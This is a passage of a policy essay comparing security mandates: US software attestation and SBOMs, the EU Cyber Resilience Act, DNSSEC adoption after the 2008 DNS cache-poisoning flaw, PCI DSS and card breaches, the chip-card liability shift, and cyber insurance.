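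The Biden White House had by then lost some confidence in the forms. The January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) said that some suppliers committed to security practices but still left well-known, exploitable flaws in their products, and it called for greater assurance that suppliers did what they had attested to. CISA would have centrally verified that forms were complete and, according to the National Law Review, audited attestations and the evidence behind them. Trump's June order cut these plans before they could be tested.

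### Lists of ingredients

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, whereas the attestation described how a company worked. The US Commerce Department set out the minimum contents of an SBOM in July 2021. It gives each component's supplier, name, version, relationship to the other components, and any other identifier that helps to look it up. It also records who compiled the list and when. OMB's 2022 memorandum let agencies ask for an SBOM if they judged the software critical enough, but OMB never required them to collect one.

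Suppose an agency runs three products: a payroll system, a mapping tool and a case-management system. A researcher discloses that Quill, a widely used open-source library, lets strangers run their own code on any machine that has it. Version 4.2 fixes the flaw. If the agency has SBOMs for its products, it can search them for earlier versions of Quill instead of writing to three suppliers and waiting for answers.

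The payroll system's SBOM lists Quill 4.1, so the agency restricts access to the system and asks for a patch. The mapping tool has Quill 4.3 and needs no action. The SBOM for the case-management system does not list Quill, so the agency takes no action there either. But that supplier listed only the components it had chosen itself. One of them, a report generator, contains Quill 4.0, so the agency has missed a vulnerable product. It may also have raised a false alarm about the payroll system, which might contain the library without ever running the faulty part.

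Something similar happened in December 2021, when a severe flaw came to light in Log4j, a Java logging library embedded in many products. Organisations spent weeks working out which of their systems contained the library.

The accuracy of an SBOM depends on the tool that generates it. For *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) ran four popular generators on 7,876 open-source projects. All four omitted components, and they produced different lists for the same projects. The researchers also showed that an attacker could exploit differences in how the tools read project files to hide a malicious package from them. For *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials*, Xia, Bi and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 practitioners and surveyed 65 more. They reported that most third-party components came without an SBOM and that the tools were immature.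 Their sample is small, and the tools may have improved since.

Even a perfect SBOM would not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor. The attackers altered a file in Orion, SolarWinds' own product, so a list of its components would have looked normal.

### The reasons for repeal, and the replies

In the memorandum rescinding the rules, Vought called the attestation system "unproven and burdensome". He objected that it had kept agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs and ignored the danger from insecure hardware. He argued that no single method suits every agency, so each should assess its own risks. The previous June, the White House had similarly accused Biden's second order of "micromanaging technical cybersecurity decisions" that departments could handle better, in a fact sheet quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements,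 Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*.

Even SAFECode, an industry association concerned with secure software, did not find the attestation especially burdensome. A company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet NIST's framework already, and the form did not require it to write up its processes or supply evidence. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered only part of the framework. It also valued having one set of requirements for the whole government, and feared that separate sets would draw staff away from building safer products.

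But if good suppliers could sign the form without changing anything, any benefit had to come from less careful suppliers, either because they improved or because agencies stopped buying from them. SAFECode offers no evidence that either happened. Its view also can't establish how heavy a burden the form was for a small supplier without a security team, for whom the three hours of paperwork would have been the smallest part.

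Others wanted better evidence than a signed form. While the requirement was still in force, a commentary at Federal News Network warned against judging the policy by the number of PDFs submitted and argued that agencies should ask for data on where software came from. After the repeal, Sonatype's *OMB Rolled Back the Rules. Security Did Not Get Easier* argued for continuous, automated evidence. Sonatype sells tools for managing software components, so it would benefit from such a policy, but the Biden White House had made the same underlying complaint a year earlier.

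Several parts of the earlier policy survived. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and have their own policies for judging whether it is safe. They may still use the old form and NIST's framework, and may write contracts that entitle them to a current SBOM on request. For cloud services, the SBOM should describe the live system that customers use. The inventory requirement is an odd one to keep in a memorandum against "software accounting", since it is the accounting that the Pentagon had failed to do.

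Suppliers may not end up with less paperwork. Davis Wright Tremaine reported that some agencies had already been sending out their own versions of CISA's form, and thought the number of versions could grow. Wiley Rein expected many agencies to keep using the common form for the time being. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trump 47's First Cybersecurity Executive Order*, written after the June 2025 order, recommended tracking how agencies behave once such decisions return to them.

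### Easier signatures and a European law

Developers could sign their code long before SolarWinds, but few open-source developers did, because signing meant guarding a secret key for years. In March 2021 the Linux Foundation announced Sigstore, a free service that removes the need for a long-lived key. A developer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes. The developer's software signs the package with a temporary key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public append-only log, an idea borrowed from Certificate Transparency.

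In 2023, npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, began accepting Sigstore-backed records of how packages were built. Python's registry, PyPI, followed in 2024. No law required them to, and neither registry made such a record a condition of publishing when it introduced the feature. Sigstore's spread is some evidence that an easy-to-use tool can achieve what a mandate does, although a signature protects nobody if no recipient checks it. A signature alone would not have helped Orion's customers, because the compromised update they received was signed. A build record is more useful because it ties a package to particular source code and a particular build service. An outsider can then compare the package with that source code, but still has to trust the build service.

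The European Union made SBOMs mandatory. Its Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must draw up an SBOM that lists at least a product's top-level dependencies. A list that stopped there missed Quill in the case-management system. Manufacturers need not publish the SBOM, but national regulators can demand to see it.

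The act also requires a manufacturer to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report later. The act set 11 September 2026 as the start of these reporting duties and 11 December 2027 as the start of most others, including the duty to keep an SBOM. On that timetable, manufacturers have to report exploited flaws for 15 months before they have to keep the SBOM that would help to find them.

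Most manufacturers will assess their own compliance, much as American suppliers did. But European regulators can inspect the documentation behind a manufacturer's declaration, keep a product off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Whether they will use these powers often enough to matter is unknown.

### Merits and politics

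The attestation rule had faults that both administrations recognized. Vought's word "unproven" is fair, because the public record contains no measure of how many suppliers changed their practices, and the largest department could not list the software the rule covered. But the rule had little time to show results, and the June 2025 order removed the checks most likely to have produced evidence of them. "Burdensome" is harder to accept as a general description, given CISA's estimate and SAFECode's reply.

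The response to these faults was a political decision. Nobody verified the forms, so the Biden White House proposed to verify them. The Trump White House made them optional instead. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington, describes the repeal as one of the few points on which the two administrations diverged over cybersecurity, so hostility to anything Biden had done doesn't fully explain it. Trump left the 2021 order standing and told NIST to develop more guidance on its framework, and M-26-05 rescinded neither the memorandum on logging nor the one on detecting intruders. The attestation requirement was easy to give up because it produced forms without a reliable way to learn from them.

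The requirement was also easy to remove. The 2021 order had called for standard contract language, and the council that writes federal purchasing regulations opened a case for this in 2023 but never finished the rule. The requirement rested only on memoranda, so a new director could end it with a two-page memorandum. Undoing a finished regulation would normally have taken a public rulemaking, with time for suppliers such as SAFECode's members to object. That might have kept suppliers submitting the forms for some years longer, without giving anyone a reason to check them.

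## The 2008 flaw in the domain name system and its two remedies

Long before SolarWinds, OMB tried to fix a security problem by memorandum. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky had found a practical way to forge answers from the domain name system, which computers use to find the numerical address behind a name such as www.nasa.gov. Software makers responded first, with a patch that took them less than four months to prepare. In August 2008, OMB ordered federal agencies to add digital signatures to the system. More than nine in ten of the world's domains still lack these signatures.

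### How forged answers became practical

When somebody visits www.nasa.gov, their computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up addresses and often belongs to their internet provider. The resolver contacts one of the root servers at the top of the system, which refers it to the servers for .gov. Those refer it to NASA's servers, which supply the address. The resolver then stores the address for a set period so that it can immediately answer anyone else who looks up the same name.

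In 2008 a resolver had almost no way to check who had sent an answer. It put an identifying number on each query and accepted the first reply with the same number. An attacker who couldn't see the query could still send a burst of false replies with different numbers and hope that one matched before the genuine answer arrived. The resolver would then store the false address and send every customer there. Engineers had known about this attack, called cache poisoning, for years. Caching also limited the danger, because after a failed attempt the resolver stored the genuine answer, and the attacker had to wait for it to expire before trying again.

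Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. According to slides from DNS-OARC (2008), an association of domain name operators, an attacker could ask about random names, which the resolver would not have stored, and put the damaging information in an additional part of the reply. Each random name gave the attacker another attempt. The government's emergency response team, US-CERT, warned that tools now existed to reliably poison a chosen domain on most current software.

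The discovery was a near miss, an event that caused no incident but made one foreseeable. The flaw was in the design, so it affected Microsoft, Cisco and every other maker of this software. Internet News' *DNS at Risk From Multivendor Cache Poisoning* reported that Kaminsky knew of no attacks using the flaw when the vendors announced it. Some attacks on servers followed, according to Dark Reading's *Feds Shift Gears & Mandate DNSSEC for All Agencies*, but none caused the mass harm that engineers had feared.

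### A larger number to guess

Kaminsky told a small group about the flaw on 19 March 2008, and engineers met on 31 March to work on a solution. On 8 July vendors released their patches together without explaining the flaw, and Kaminsky planned to withhold the details until a conference on 7 August. CircleID's *Not a Guessing Game*, by the coordinator of the vendors' response, describes the reaction as mostly negative. Technical details were on public websites by 23 July, according to a timeline kept by JVN (2008), a Japanese vulnerability database, so operators had about two weeks to install the patch before attackers could read how the flaw worked.

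The patch used a technique that the programmer Dan Bernstein had already devised. A query leaves the resolver through a numbered port, and the reply has to come back to the same port. Most resolvers had picked a port when they started and used it for every query, so an attacker had to guess only the identifier. The patch made them choose a random port for each query.

The identifier has 16 bits, so it can take 65,536 values. A port number also has 16 bits, although some ports are unavailable. An attacker who has to guess both faces up to about 4 billion combinations.

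Suppose an attacker can deliver 100 different guesses before the real reply arrives, and can make ten attempts a second. If the attacker has to guess only the identifier, each attempt has a 1 in 655 chance of success, and the attack succeeds after about a minute on average. If the attacker also has to guess the port, the chance falls to about 1 in 43 million, and the average time rises to 50 days of heavy traffic that somebody would probably notice.

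The patch makes forgery unlikely but does not detect it. It can also be much less effective when a resolver is behind equipment that rewrites port numbers, as in many office networks. *CVE-2008-1447* (2025), an advisory from ISC, which maintains the widely used BIND software, describes newer versions of BIND as more resilient and calls the signing system "the only full solution".

### How signatures work

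That system is DNSSEC (Domain Name System Security Extensions). The administrator of a zone, a block of names managed together such as nasa.gov, signs its records with a private key and publishes the matching public key. A validating resolver checks the signatures and rejects any record whose signature is wrong. A forger who guesses the identifier and port still can't sign a false record without the private key.

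The resolver also has to verify that the public key is genuine, so the zone above publishes a signed fingerprint of the key, called a delegation signer record. The root publishes one for .gov's key, and .gov publishes one for nasa.gov's, so the resolver needs only the root's key to start.

The Internet Engineering Task Force had already published a first version of DNSSEC in 1997 and the current one in 2005. But in July 2008 neither the root nor .com had signed its records, and the companies that register domains had no ready way to pass keys along. The coordinator therefore presented the patch as a workaround until DNSSEC was ready.

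### The federal deadline

OMB issued memorandum M-08-23, *Securing the Federal Government's Domain Name System Infrastructure* (Evans, 2008), six weeks after the patch. It extended a 2006 policy that had covered only the more sensitive systems. The memorandum required the operators of .gov to sign that domain by January 2009 and every agency to sign its own domains by December 2009. Agencies had two weeks to submit draft plans. OMB would then track their progress through annual security reports, but the memorandum set no penalty for missing the deadline.

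The operators of .gov were a month late (Rose, 2012, *Progress of DNS Security Deployment in the Federal Government*), and the agencies were much later. A survey of 360 agencies by Secure64, a company that sells domain name products, found that only 20 per cent had signed by the deadline (The Register, 2010, *80% of fed sites miss DNS Security deadline*). OMB declined to say why it had not enforced the date, according to Slashdot's news summary, *80% of .gov Web Sites Miss DNSSEC Deadline*. In mid-2011 the security executive Rod Rasmussen tested 1,734 domains covered by the order and found 41 per cent working correctly. In *DNSSEC Deployment in .GOV*, he also asked what the penalties were for not complying, or the benefits of complying.

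By March 2012 the figure was 910 federal zones, or 54 per cent. Secure64 found that 205 of 359 agencies were signing then, but The Register's *Scores of US federal agencies still open to 2008 cache attack* (2012) notes that only 161 had linked their signatures to the zone above. Without that link, a resolver cannot trust the signature.

Much of the later progress came after administrators began receiving help and regular scan results. In April 2011 a group of federal volunteers, the DNSSEC Tiger Team, began offering training and a mailing list where administrators could ask awkward questions in private. Within weeks the Department of Homeland Security was scanning every federal zone and sending results weekly to administrators and monthly to agencies' chief information officers. Rose compared the errors in one month that spring with those in a month a year later. They fell from 72 to 15,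 even though more zones had signatures, and the average time to replace expired signatures fell from six days to two.

Rose's employer, NIST, helped lead the team. The training began at almost the same time as the scans, so the figures can't show which worked. Agencies were also closing unwanted domains, which raised the percentage signed even when no more domains were signed. Still, agencies had missed the deadline when OMB relied on their annual reports, and they improved when somebody outside tested their domains every week and told their managers the results.

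The think tank ITIF (2017) tested 297 federal websites in late 2016 and found DNSSEC errors, including missing signatures, on 10 per cent. Most of the sampled sites therefore met the requirement seven years after the deadline. NIST's *Estimating IPv6 & DNSSEC External Service Deployment Status* explains how the agency still tests .gov domains every day for signatures and the link to .gov.

### Why the patch spread faster

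An operator that installed the patch protected its own customers immediately, whether or not anyone else installed it. A small number of vendors wrote the code, operators received it like any other update, and nobody had to coordinate with NASA or the administrators of .gov.

DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the domain's owner has signed the domain and the user's resolver validates the signatures. Let *b* be the yearly value to the owner of stopping forgeries if every resolver validated, and *o* the expected yearly loss, in the same case, from the owner's own mistakes locking out genuine visitors. If a share *v* of lookups goes through validating resolvers and upkeep costs *c* a year, signing is worth roughly *v* × (*b* − *o*) − *c* a year. When *v* is close to zero, the owner pays *c* and gets almost nothing. As *v* rises, signing stops more forgeries, but the owner's mistakes also lock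 out more visitors.

Federal agencies signed their domains when almost no one was checking the signatures. Rose writes that very few clients, if any, were validating in March 2011. This probably explains why some faulty signatures stayed in place for up to 27 days, since visitors who weren't checking them had nothing to complain about. By 2012 Comcast was the only major American internet provider validating for all its customers. That January NASA made a mistake in changing its keys, and Comcast's customers could not reach nasa.gov, though customers of other providers could. Rose observes that users in this position complain on social media first and to their provider second, so Comcast took the blame for NASA's error.

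A resolver also has to accept unsigned domains, because rejecting them would cut its users off from most of the internet. DNSSEC therefore penalises owners who sign incorrectly but not those who never sign. A similar incentive discouraged websites from pinning.

The tools were free, but an expert quoted in Nextgov's *Most federal websites fail to install add-ons for thwarting site redirects* (2011) said the expense lay in having someone trained to exchange the keys. Keys need replacing and signatures expire. Rose saw more errors in the holiday months, when administrators were away.

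Outside government, an owner often has to copy the fingerprint by hand from the company that runs its domain to the company that registered it. *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues, 2025) found 3.1 million domains whose records carried signatures but lacked the fingerprint in the zone above. Seven of the 20 largest companies that run domains did not offer DNSSEC at all. At GoDaddy, the largest, 0.2 per cent of 56 million domains had working signatures. At Google Domains and the French company OVH, which switched DNSSEC on by default, the shares were 45 and 44 per cent. Defaults seem to matter far more than owners' opinions of DNSSEC, since most owners have probably never heard of it.

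### Signing and validation today

Misell and colleagues examined more than 287 million domains in 2025 and found that 5.5 per cent had valid, linked signatures. That matches the rate for .com and .net published by Verisign, which operates both. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), a guest article published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, puts signing worldwide at 7 per cent in 2025 and validation at 36 per cent. Signing is somewhat more common among popular sites, at 18 per cent of the top thousand domains according to Jantzen and Thomassen's *Towards an Industry Best Practice for DS Automation* (2025).

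Validation is ahead of signing because fewer people have to act. A provider can turn it on for millions of customers, or send their lookups to a public resolver that already validates. In September 2026, CircleID's *DNSSEC Validation Climbs Across Africa Ahead of Root Key Rollover* reported validation rates of 53 per cent across Africa and nearly 98 per cent in Ghana. But validation does not protect a Ghanaian user who visits an unsigned site.

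If signing and validation were independent, about 2.5 per cent of pairs of user and domain (7 per cent of 36 per cent) would have both. The share in actual traffic may be lower. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, found that 9.9 per cent of queries between July and September were for signed domains and only 0.57 per cent had validation from end to end. Cloudflare handles only part of the internet's traffic, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

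### The case for a slow success

In early 2010, Steve Crocker, an engineer who had long worked on DNSSEC, was cheerful about the missed deadline. "Missing the mark by one year is pretty good news in this business," he said, as quoted in the DNSSEC Deployment Initiative's *U.S. federal DNSSEC deployment lags behind deadline*. Most agencies missed it by more than a year, but his optimism was partly justified. Misell and colleagues cite earlier research that found signing rates of 0.6 to 1.0 per cent in 2017, so the 2025 figure is at least five times higher. Over the same period, the share of domains failing validation fell from 2 per cent or more to 0.2 per cent.

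The central system works too. On 11 October 2026 the root began signing with a new key, which every validating resolver had to recognise. Four days later ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, said the change had gone as planned, though it had received reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

Signing rose from about 1 per cent to 5.5 per cent of domains in eight years. It would reach half of all domains in about 80 more years if it kept gaining the same number of percentage points each year, or in about ten if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. Neither projection is very reliable, because the two surveys did not cover identical sets of domains.

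Supporters of DNSSEC now want to eliminate the manual copying. A domain's operator can publish a signed request for a new fingerprint, which the zone above can check and install automatically. Registries in Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic already do this. Switzerland also pays registrars one franc a year per signed domain. Misell and colleagues credit such payments for the number of Swiss companies that support automation, although the Swiss registry's early adoption may explain as much. In 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force published its recommended practice, *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation* (Sheng and Thomassen).

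Even with automation, someone has to decide to sign a domain. Ramil Mastiyev tested 905 domains in August 2026 for CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story*. Governments outside the United States had signed 34 per cent of theirs, the largest cloud companies 20 per cent and sports brands 3 per cent. Mastiyev argues that the difference depends less on technical skill than on whether signing is part of somebody's job. The sample is small and Mastiyev designed the test, but a shortage of engineers is unlikely to explain the cloud companies' result.

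Domains ending in .com, the largest group at about 42 per cent of all domains, cannot use automatic updates yet. The .com registry needs ICANN's approval to offer these updates, and ICANN had not given it as of August 2026.

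## Payment card breaches, chip cards and annual security assessments

Card networks can set conditions for any shop that wants to take cards, whereas nobody can make the owner of a .com domain sign it. The networks have used this power to fight the theft of card numbers. Since 2004 they have required businesses that handle cards to follow a long security standard, and the larger ones must pass an assessment against it every year. Since October 2015 they have also made American shops and banks that don't use chip cards pay for most of the counterfeiting that chips would have prevented.

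### Four breaches

A magnetic stripe stores the card number, expiry date and other details unencrypted, so anyone who copies them can put them on another card. That made large collections of card data worth stealing.

CardSystems Solutions processed payments for more than 119,000 small and mid-size merchants. In May 2005 it told its bank that hackers had broken in, and the breach exposed up to 40 million cards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that CardSystems had stored data it had no reason to keep and had neglected low-cost defences against SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands through a web form. The company agreed to outside audits every two years for 20 years. The FTC had no power to seek a civil penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CardSystems Settles Charges*.

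The retailer TJX found suspicious software on its systems on 18 December 2006. An intruder had first gained access in July 2005, and TJX believed this was through the wireless networks of two shops, which used outdated encryption. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Report of an Investigation into the Security, Collection and Retention of Personal Information* (2007) gives an estimate of 45 million affected cards. Card-network executives later put the number at 94 million or more, according to the Los Angeles Times article *TJX breach may be double previous estimate*.

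According to *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010), intruders broke into Heartland, a large American payment processor, in late 2007 through a flaw in a web form written eight years earlier. They spent almost six months getting into the payment network, where their software copied card numbers from 14 May to 19 August 2008. The usual figure of 130 million cards comes from a court document, and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems* notes that it includes cards from the grocery chain Hannaford, which had disclosed a breach of 4.2 million cards.

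In November 2013, attackers got into Target's network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They installed software on the tills that read card details from memory before encryption, and took 40 million card numbers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which relies largely on press accounts, describes urgent alerts from Target's own security software. Staff did not act on them, and Target learned of the theft from the Justice Department on 12 December.

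Three of these four companies had recently passed an assessment. CardSystems passed in June 2004, under the Visa programme that preceded the industry standard. Heartland passed in April 2008, weeks before the copying began, and said it had passed in each of the past five years. Target passed two months before its breach. The fourth company, TJX, did not comply with the standard when the intruder got in. A fifth company, the processor RBS WorldPay, passed in June 2008 and disclosed a breach that December.

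### Who checks, who pays and who punishes

Visa released the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in December 2004, and five card networks founded a council in 2006 to maintain it. The standard has 12 main requirements. A business must control traffic into its network, replace default settings such as factory passwords, protect stored card data and encrypt that data when it crosses public networks. It must also defend against malicious software, keep its own software secure, limit access to people who need it, give each user an individual login and lock up the equipment. Finally, it must log all access, test security regularly and maintain written policies.

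Outside assessors check the larger businesses, while smaller merchants generally assess themselves with a questionnaire. By 2010 the council had approved about 100 assessment companies. The business hires and pays its own assessor, but those who rely on the result are mostly banks, card networks and shoppers. An assessor known for giving failing results may have trouble finding new clients.

Assessments also depend on judgement. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) says that whether a requirement is in place "still is largely a matter of subjective opinion" and depends partly on how far assessors are willing to probe. Verizon sells these assessments, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. Assessors' clients may not want much probing. Forrester's *Beyond the Heartland Incident* argued that merchants choose the cheapest processor that has passed, which gives processors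 a reason to do the minimum.

Merrick Bank agreed to sponsor CardSystems' transactions on condition that the company passed a security assessment. After the breach, which Merrick said cost it about $16 million, the bank sued the assessor, Savvis, for negligence. InfoLawGroup's *Merrick Bank v. Savvis* (2009) called the suit one of the first known cases of its kind. If such suits had become common, assessors would have had a reason to please the banks as well as their clients.

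The PCI Security Standards Council owns the standard, but its chief technology officer says in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018) that enforcing it is not the council's role. The card networks can fine a merchant's bank or processor, which usually passes the fine on. eWeek reported from court filings that Visa fined TJX's processor $880,000 in 2007 and threatened another $100,000 a month until TJX stopped storing prohibited data. TJX had made a profit of $1.4 billion the year before. Visa also raised the possibility of disconnecting TJX, though Visa and its banks would then have lost a large retailer's business.

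The same filings contain emails showing how TJX weighed the standard in 2005. Its chief information officer suggested postponing an upgrade of the wireless encryption to save money, because the standard did not yet require it. A colleague replied that the company might have some leeway under the standard but was still vulnerable to intruders. A later draft memo described TJX as not truly compliant and added, "This becomes an issue if this fact becomes known". The breach cost far more than the fines, and TJX set aside $203 million for it. But the company faced that cost only after the breach, and a manager who thought a break-in unlikely could easily ignore it.

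### Compliance between assessments

Since 2008 Verizon has tracked the share of businesses that still meet every requirement when assessed several months before the annual deadline. Nearly all have passed a previous assessment, so the figures show how many stay compliant between assessments. Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* (2019) gives a low of 11.1 per cent in 2012. eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) puts that figure in 2013 and implies 7.5 per cent for the year before. Verizon's 2015 report had 20 per cent passing, according to Digital Transactions. The later figures follow.

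| Year | Businesses meeting every requirement | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The first column makes security look worse than it was. In 2023 six businesses in seven failed, yet the average business had more than 95 per cent of its controls in place. A business fails if it misses even one control, and the standard has hundreds. If a business had 250 controls and each worked 99 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, all 250 would be working at once only about 8 per cent of the time.

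The missing controls still matter. Regular security testing, which would reveal failures in the other requirements, was the weakest requirement in almost every year. In 2023 a quarter of the controls for keeping an inventory of relevant equipment were missing, a problem the Pentagon has also had.

The samples are also small. Judging from Verizon's percentages, they included roughly 35 businesses in 2022 and 65 in 2023, all large enough to need an outside assessor. Verizon attributes part of the 2023 drop to the work of moving to a new version of the standard. The series can support the claim that most businesses let something lapse between assessments, but probably few conclusions about year-to-year changes.

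### Did the standard help anyway?

Famous breaches at companies that had passed their assessments don't prove that the assessments were useless. Suppose 900 of 1,000 businesses pass and 1 per cent of them suffer a breach, while 5 per cent of the other 100 do. Nine of the 14 breached businesses would have passed, even though businesses that passed had a fifth of the risk of those that didn't. Estimating the real effect would require comparing breach rates in the two groups and allowing for the likelihood that careful businesses pass more easily. News coverage doesn't provide those rates because it leaves out businesses that passed and had no breach.

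Some signs suggest that the standard did improve basic security. At CardSystems and TJX, the intruders found data that the companies had stored. At Heartland and Target, they had to capture it as it moved through the system. In 2009, Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, described this technique as relatively new. The standard restricts what a business may store, so thieves may have changed methods because there was less stored data to steal. Heartland's routine upgrades under the standard also seem to have shut down the thieves' software, according to a trade report quoted in *More Heartland details leak out and some may be trying to leak back in* (2009), although the thieves might have switched it off themselves.

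But the thieves got more cards from Heartland than from CardSystems. The standard required companies to encrypt card data in storage and on public networks, but not on internal networks like Heartland's. American Banker's *Heartland Breach Highlights Processing's New Data Risks* (2009) noted that the rules allowed unencrypted card data where the intruders installed their software. An honest assessor could therefore have approved Heartland's lack of encryption there. The flaw in the web form is harder to excuse, because several annual assessments had missed it. Carr complained that assessors did not share what they knew about current attacks, and proposed that they do so without naming clients.

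PCI DSS has lasted more than twenty years, and card businesses still spend money on it. Most of its controls seem to be in place most of the time, and nobody could show as much for the attestations that followed SolarWinds. The value of the yearly certificate is doubtful, because a business can fall out of compliance within months and face no penalty until the next assessment or breach.

### How a chip prevents counterfeiting

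PCI DSS is meant to stop thieves from getting card numbers, whereas a chip makes stolen numbers less useful. The chip is a tiny computer containing a secret key that never leaves the card. For each purchase, the terminal sends the chip the amount and a fresh random number. The chip combines these with a counter and the key to produce a one-time code. The customer's bank can calculate the correct code, and refuses the payment if the chip's code doesn't match. A thief who records the whole exchange gets the card number but can't reuse the code for another purchase.

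Chips would have made it much harder for the attackers at Target to turn card numbers into working cards, but would not have stopped them from collecting the numbers. Chips have limits even in shops. Most chip cards kept a magnetic stripe for older terminals, and British researchers found several ways around the chip's protections. American banks mostly asked for a signature instead of a PIN, which did little to stop anyone using a stolen card.

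By the end of 2012, more than 75 per cent of terminals outside the United States already used chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*. American networks had long argued that they didn't need chips because their terminals could check each payment with the bank immediately. Chip cards also faced a problem much like DNSSEC's. A bank gained nothing by paying $2.20 for a chip card instead of $0.50 for an ordinary one if shops couldn't read the chip, and a shop gained nothing from a new terminal if its customers' cards had no chips.

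The networks dealt with this by changing who paid for fraud. Previously, when somebody used a counterfeit card in a shop, the bank that had issued the genuine card generally bore the loss. From 1 October 2015, the loss went to whichever side had not adopted chips. The shop paid if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only the stripe, and the bank paid if the shop had a chip terminal but the card had no chip. Petrol stations and cash machines had a later deadline.

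A Visa guide from June 2013 already gives the date for this rule, five months before the Target break-in, so the breach did not produce the rule. The breach did make the delay embarrassing, and members of Congress asked through much of early 2014 why American cards still had magnetic stripes.

### A shop decides whether to buy

Estimates at the time put a new terminal at $300 to $600, or about $1,000 with installation and training. Suppose an electronics shop needs three at $1,000 each and expects them to last five years, which works out to $600 a year. The shop takes $1.5 million a year in card payments, and counterfeit copies of chip cards account for 0.1 per cent of that, or $1,500. Before October 2015 the banks absorb that loss, so the shop would spend $600 a year on terminals and only the banks would save money. Afterwards the shop bears the loss until it buys the terminals, so buying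 them saves it a net $900 a year.

A café with one terminal and $150,000 in card payments does better to wait, because a chip terminal costs $200 a year and the expected loss from fraud is only $150. But as other shops install chip terminals, counterfeiters have fewer places to use fake cards. If fraud at the café rises to 0.15 per cent of sales, the expected loss becomes $225 and the terminal is worth buying. The pressure to adopt chips therefore grows as more shops adopt them, without anyone having to inspect the café.

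Some early evidence of this movement came from Visa's comparison, reported by Time, of five merchants that had started accepting chip cards with five that had not. Counterfeit fraud fell by more than 18 per cent in the first group and rose by more than 11 per cent in the second. Ten merchants are too few to settle the matter, especially since Visa chose them.

American merchants adopted chip cards quickly. Visa (2019) counted 392,000 merchant locations accepting them in September 2015 and 3.7 million, or 80 per cent of American storefronts, in June 2019. The number of Visa chip cards rose from 159 million to 521 million. Between September 2015 and March 2019, the dollar value of counterfeit fraud fell by 87 per cent at merchants that had upgraded and by 62 per cent across all merchants. Visa was promoting its own programme, and some of the decline might have happened anyway. But the decline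 was large, it was greater at merchants that had upgraded, and it has a clear mechanism. Chip terminals are still ordinary equipment in American shops in 2026, so the practice has lasted.

Total card fraud fell by less than these figures suggest, if it fell at all. Visa's figures cover only fraud in person. Even that fell by just 40 per cent overall, because the chip did not stop people from using stolen cards. Websites can't read chips, so thieves can still try stolen card numbers online, and chips gave them a strong reason to do so. The liability shift solved a narrow problem very well but probably moved some of the fraud online.

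The chip rule and PCI DSS both had powerful owners, and the tools needed to comply were already on sale. The rules differed much more in how they were enforced. The payment record shows whether the terminal read a chip, so the card networks could assign each counterfeit loss without hiring an assessor or proving that anyone had been careless. A merchant that let its PCI DSS controls lapse might pay nothing for years. But enforcement doesn't fully explain why the chip rule worked better, because the rule was also much simpler. A shop had to replace a machine once, whereas PCI DSS requires a business to maintain hundreds of controls every day.

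### Insurance

Security engineer Ross Anderson observes in *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) that systems often fail because one party pays for protection while another bears the risk. The liability shift made the same party responsible for both. Insurance can separate them again, since a company that expects its insurer to pay has less reason to prevent a breach. In principle, an insurer could correct this by inspecting its customers and charging careless ones more.

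The card breaches offer little evidence that insurers did so effectively. By November 2014 Target had counted $248 million in costs from its breach and expected insurance to cover $90 million. Heartland paid about $140 million and recovered tens of millions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heartland Payment Systems*. Global Payments, a processor that disclosed a breach in 2012, recovered $20 million of its $157 million in costs. In each case the insurer's only visible contribution was a payment after the breach. Three large claims can't show how many breaches insurers prevented, but an insurer assessing Target in October 2013 would have found a new certificate of compliance and probably little else that was easy to check.

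Insurers have had longer to learn about locks and fire, with mixed results. The American insurance industry set up a joint testing laboratory in 1894, which later began approving locks and other security products. Insurers pay for many burglary losses, so they have a reason to want honest tests. But Anderson writes that such laboratories get much of their income from testing fees, as card assessors do, and that their standards can fall behind the burglars' tools. Insurance laboratories in some countries, including Germany, have withdrawn approvals as attacks improved. American laboratories appear reluctant to do so, and Anderson suggests this may be because they fear being sued.

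## Duties to report breaches and attacks

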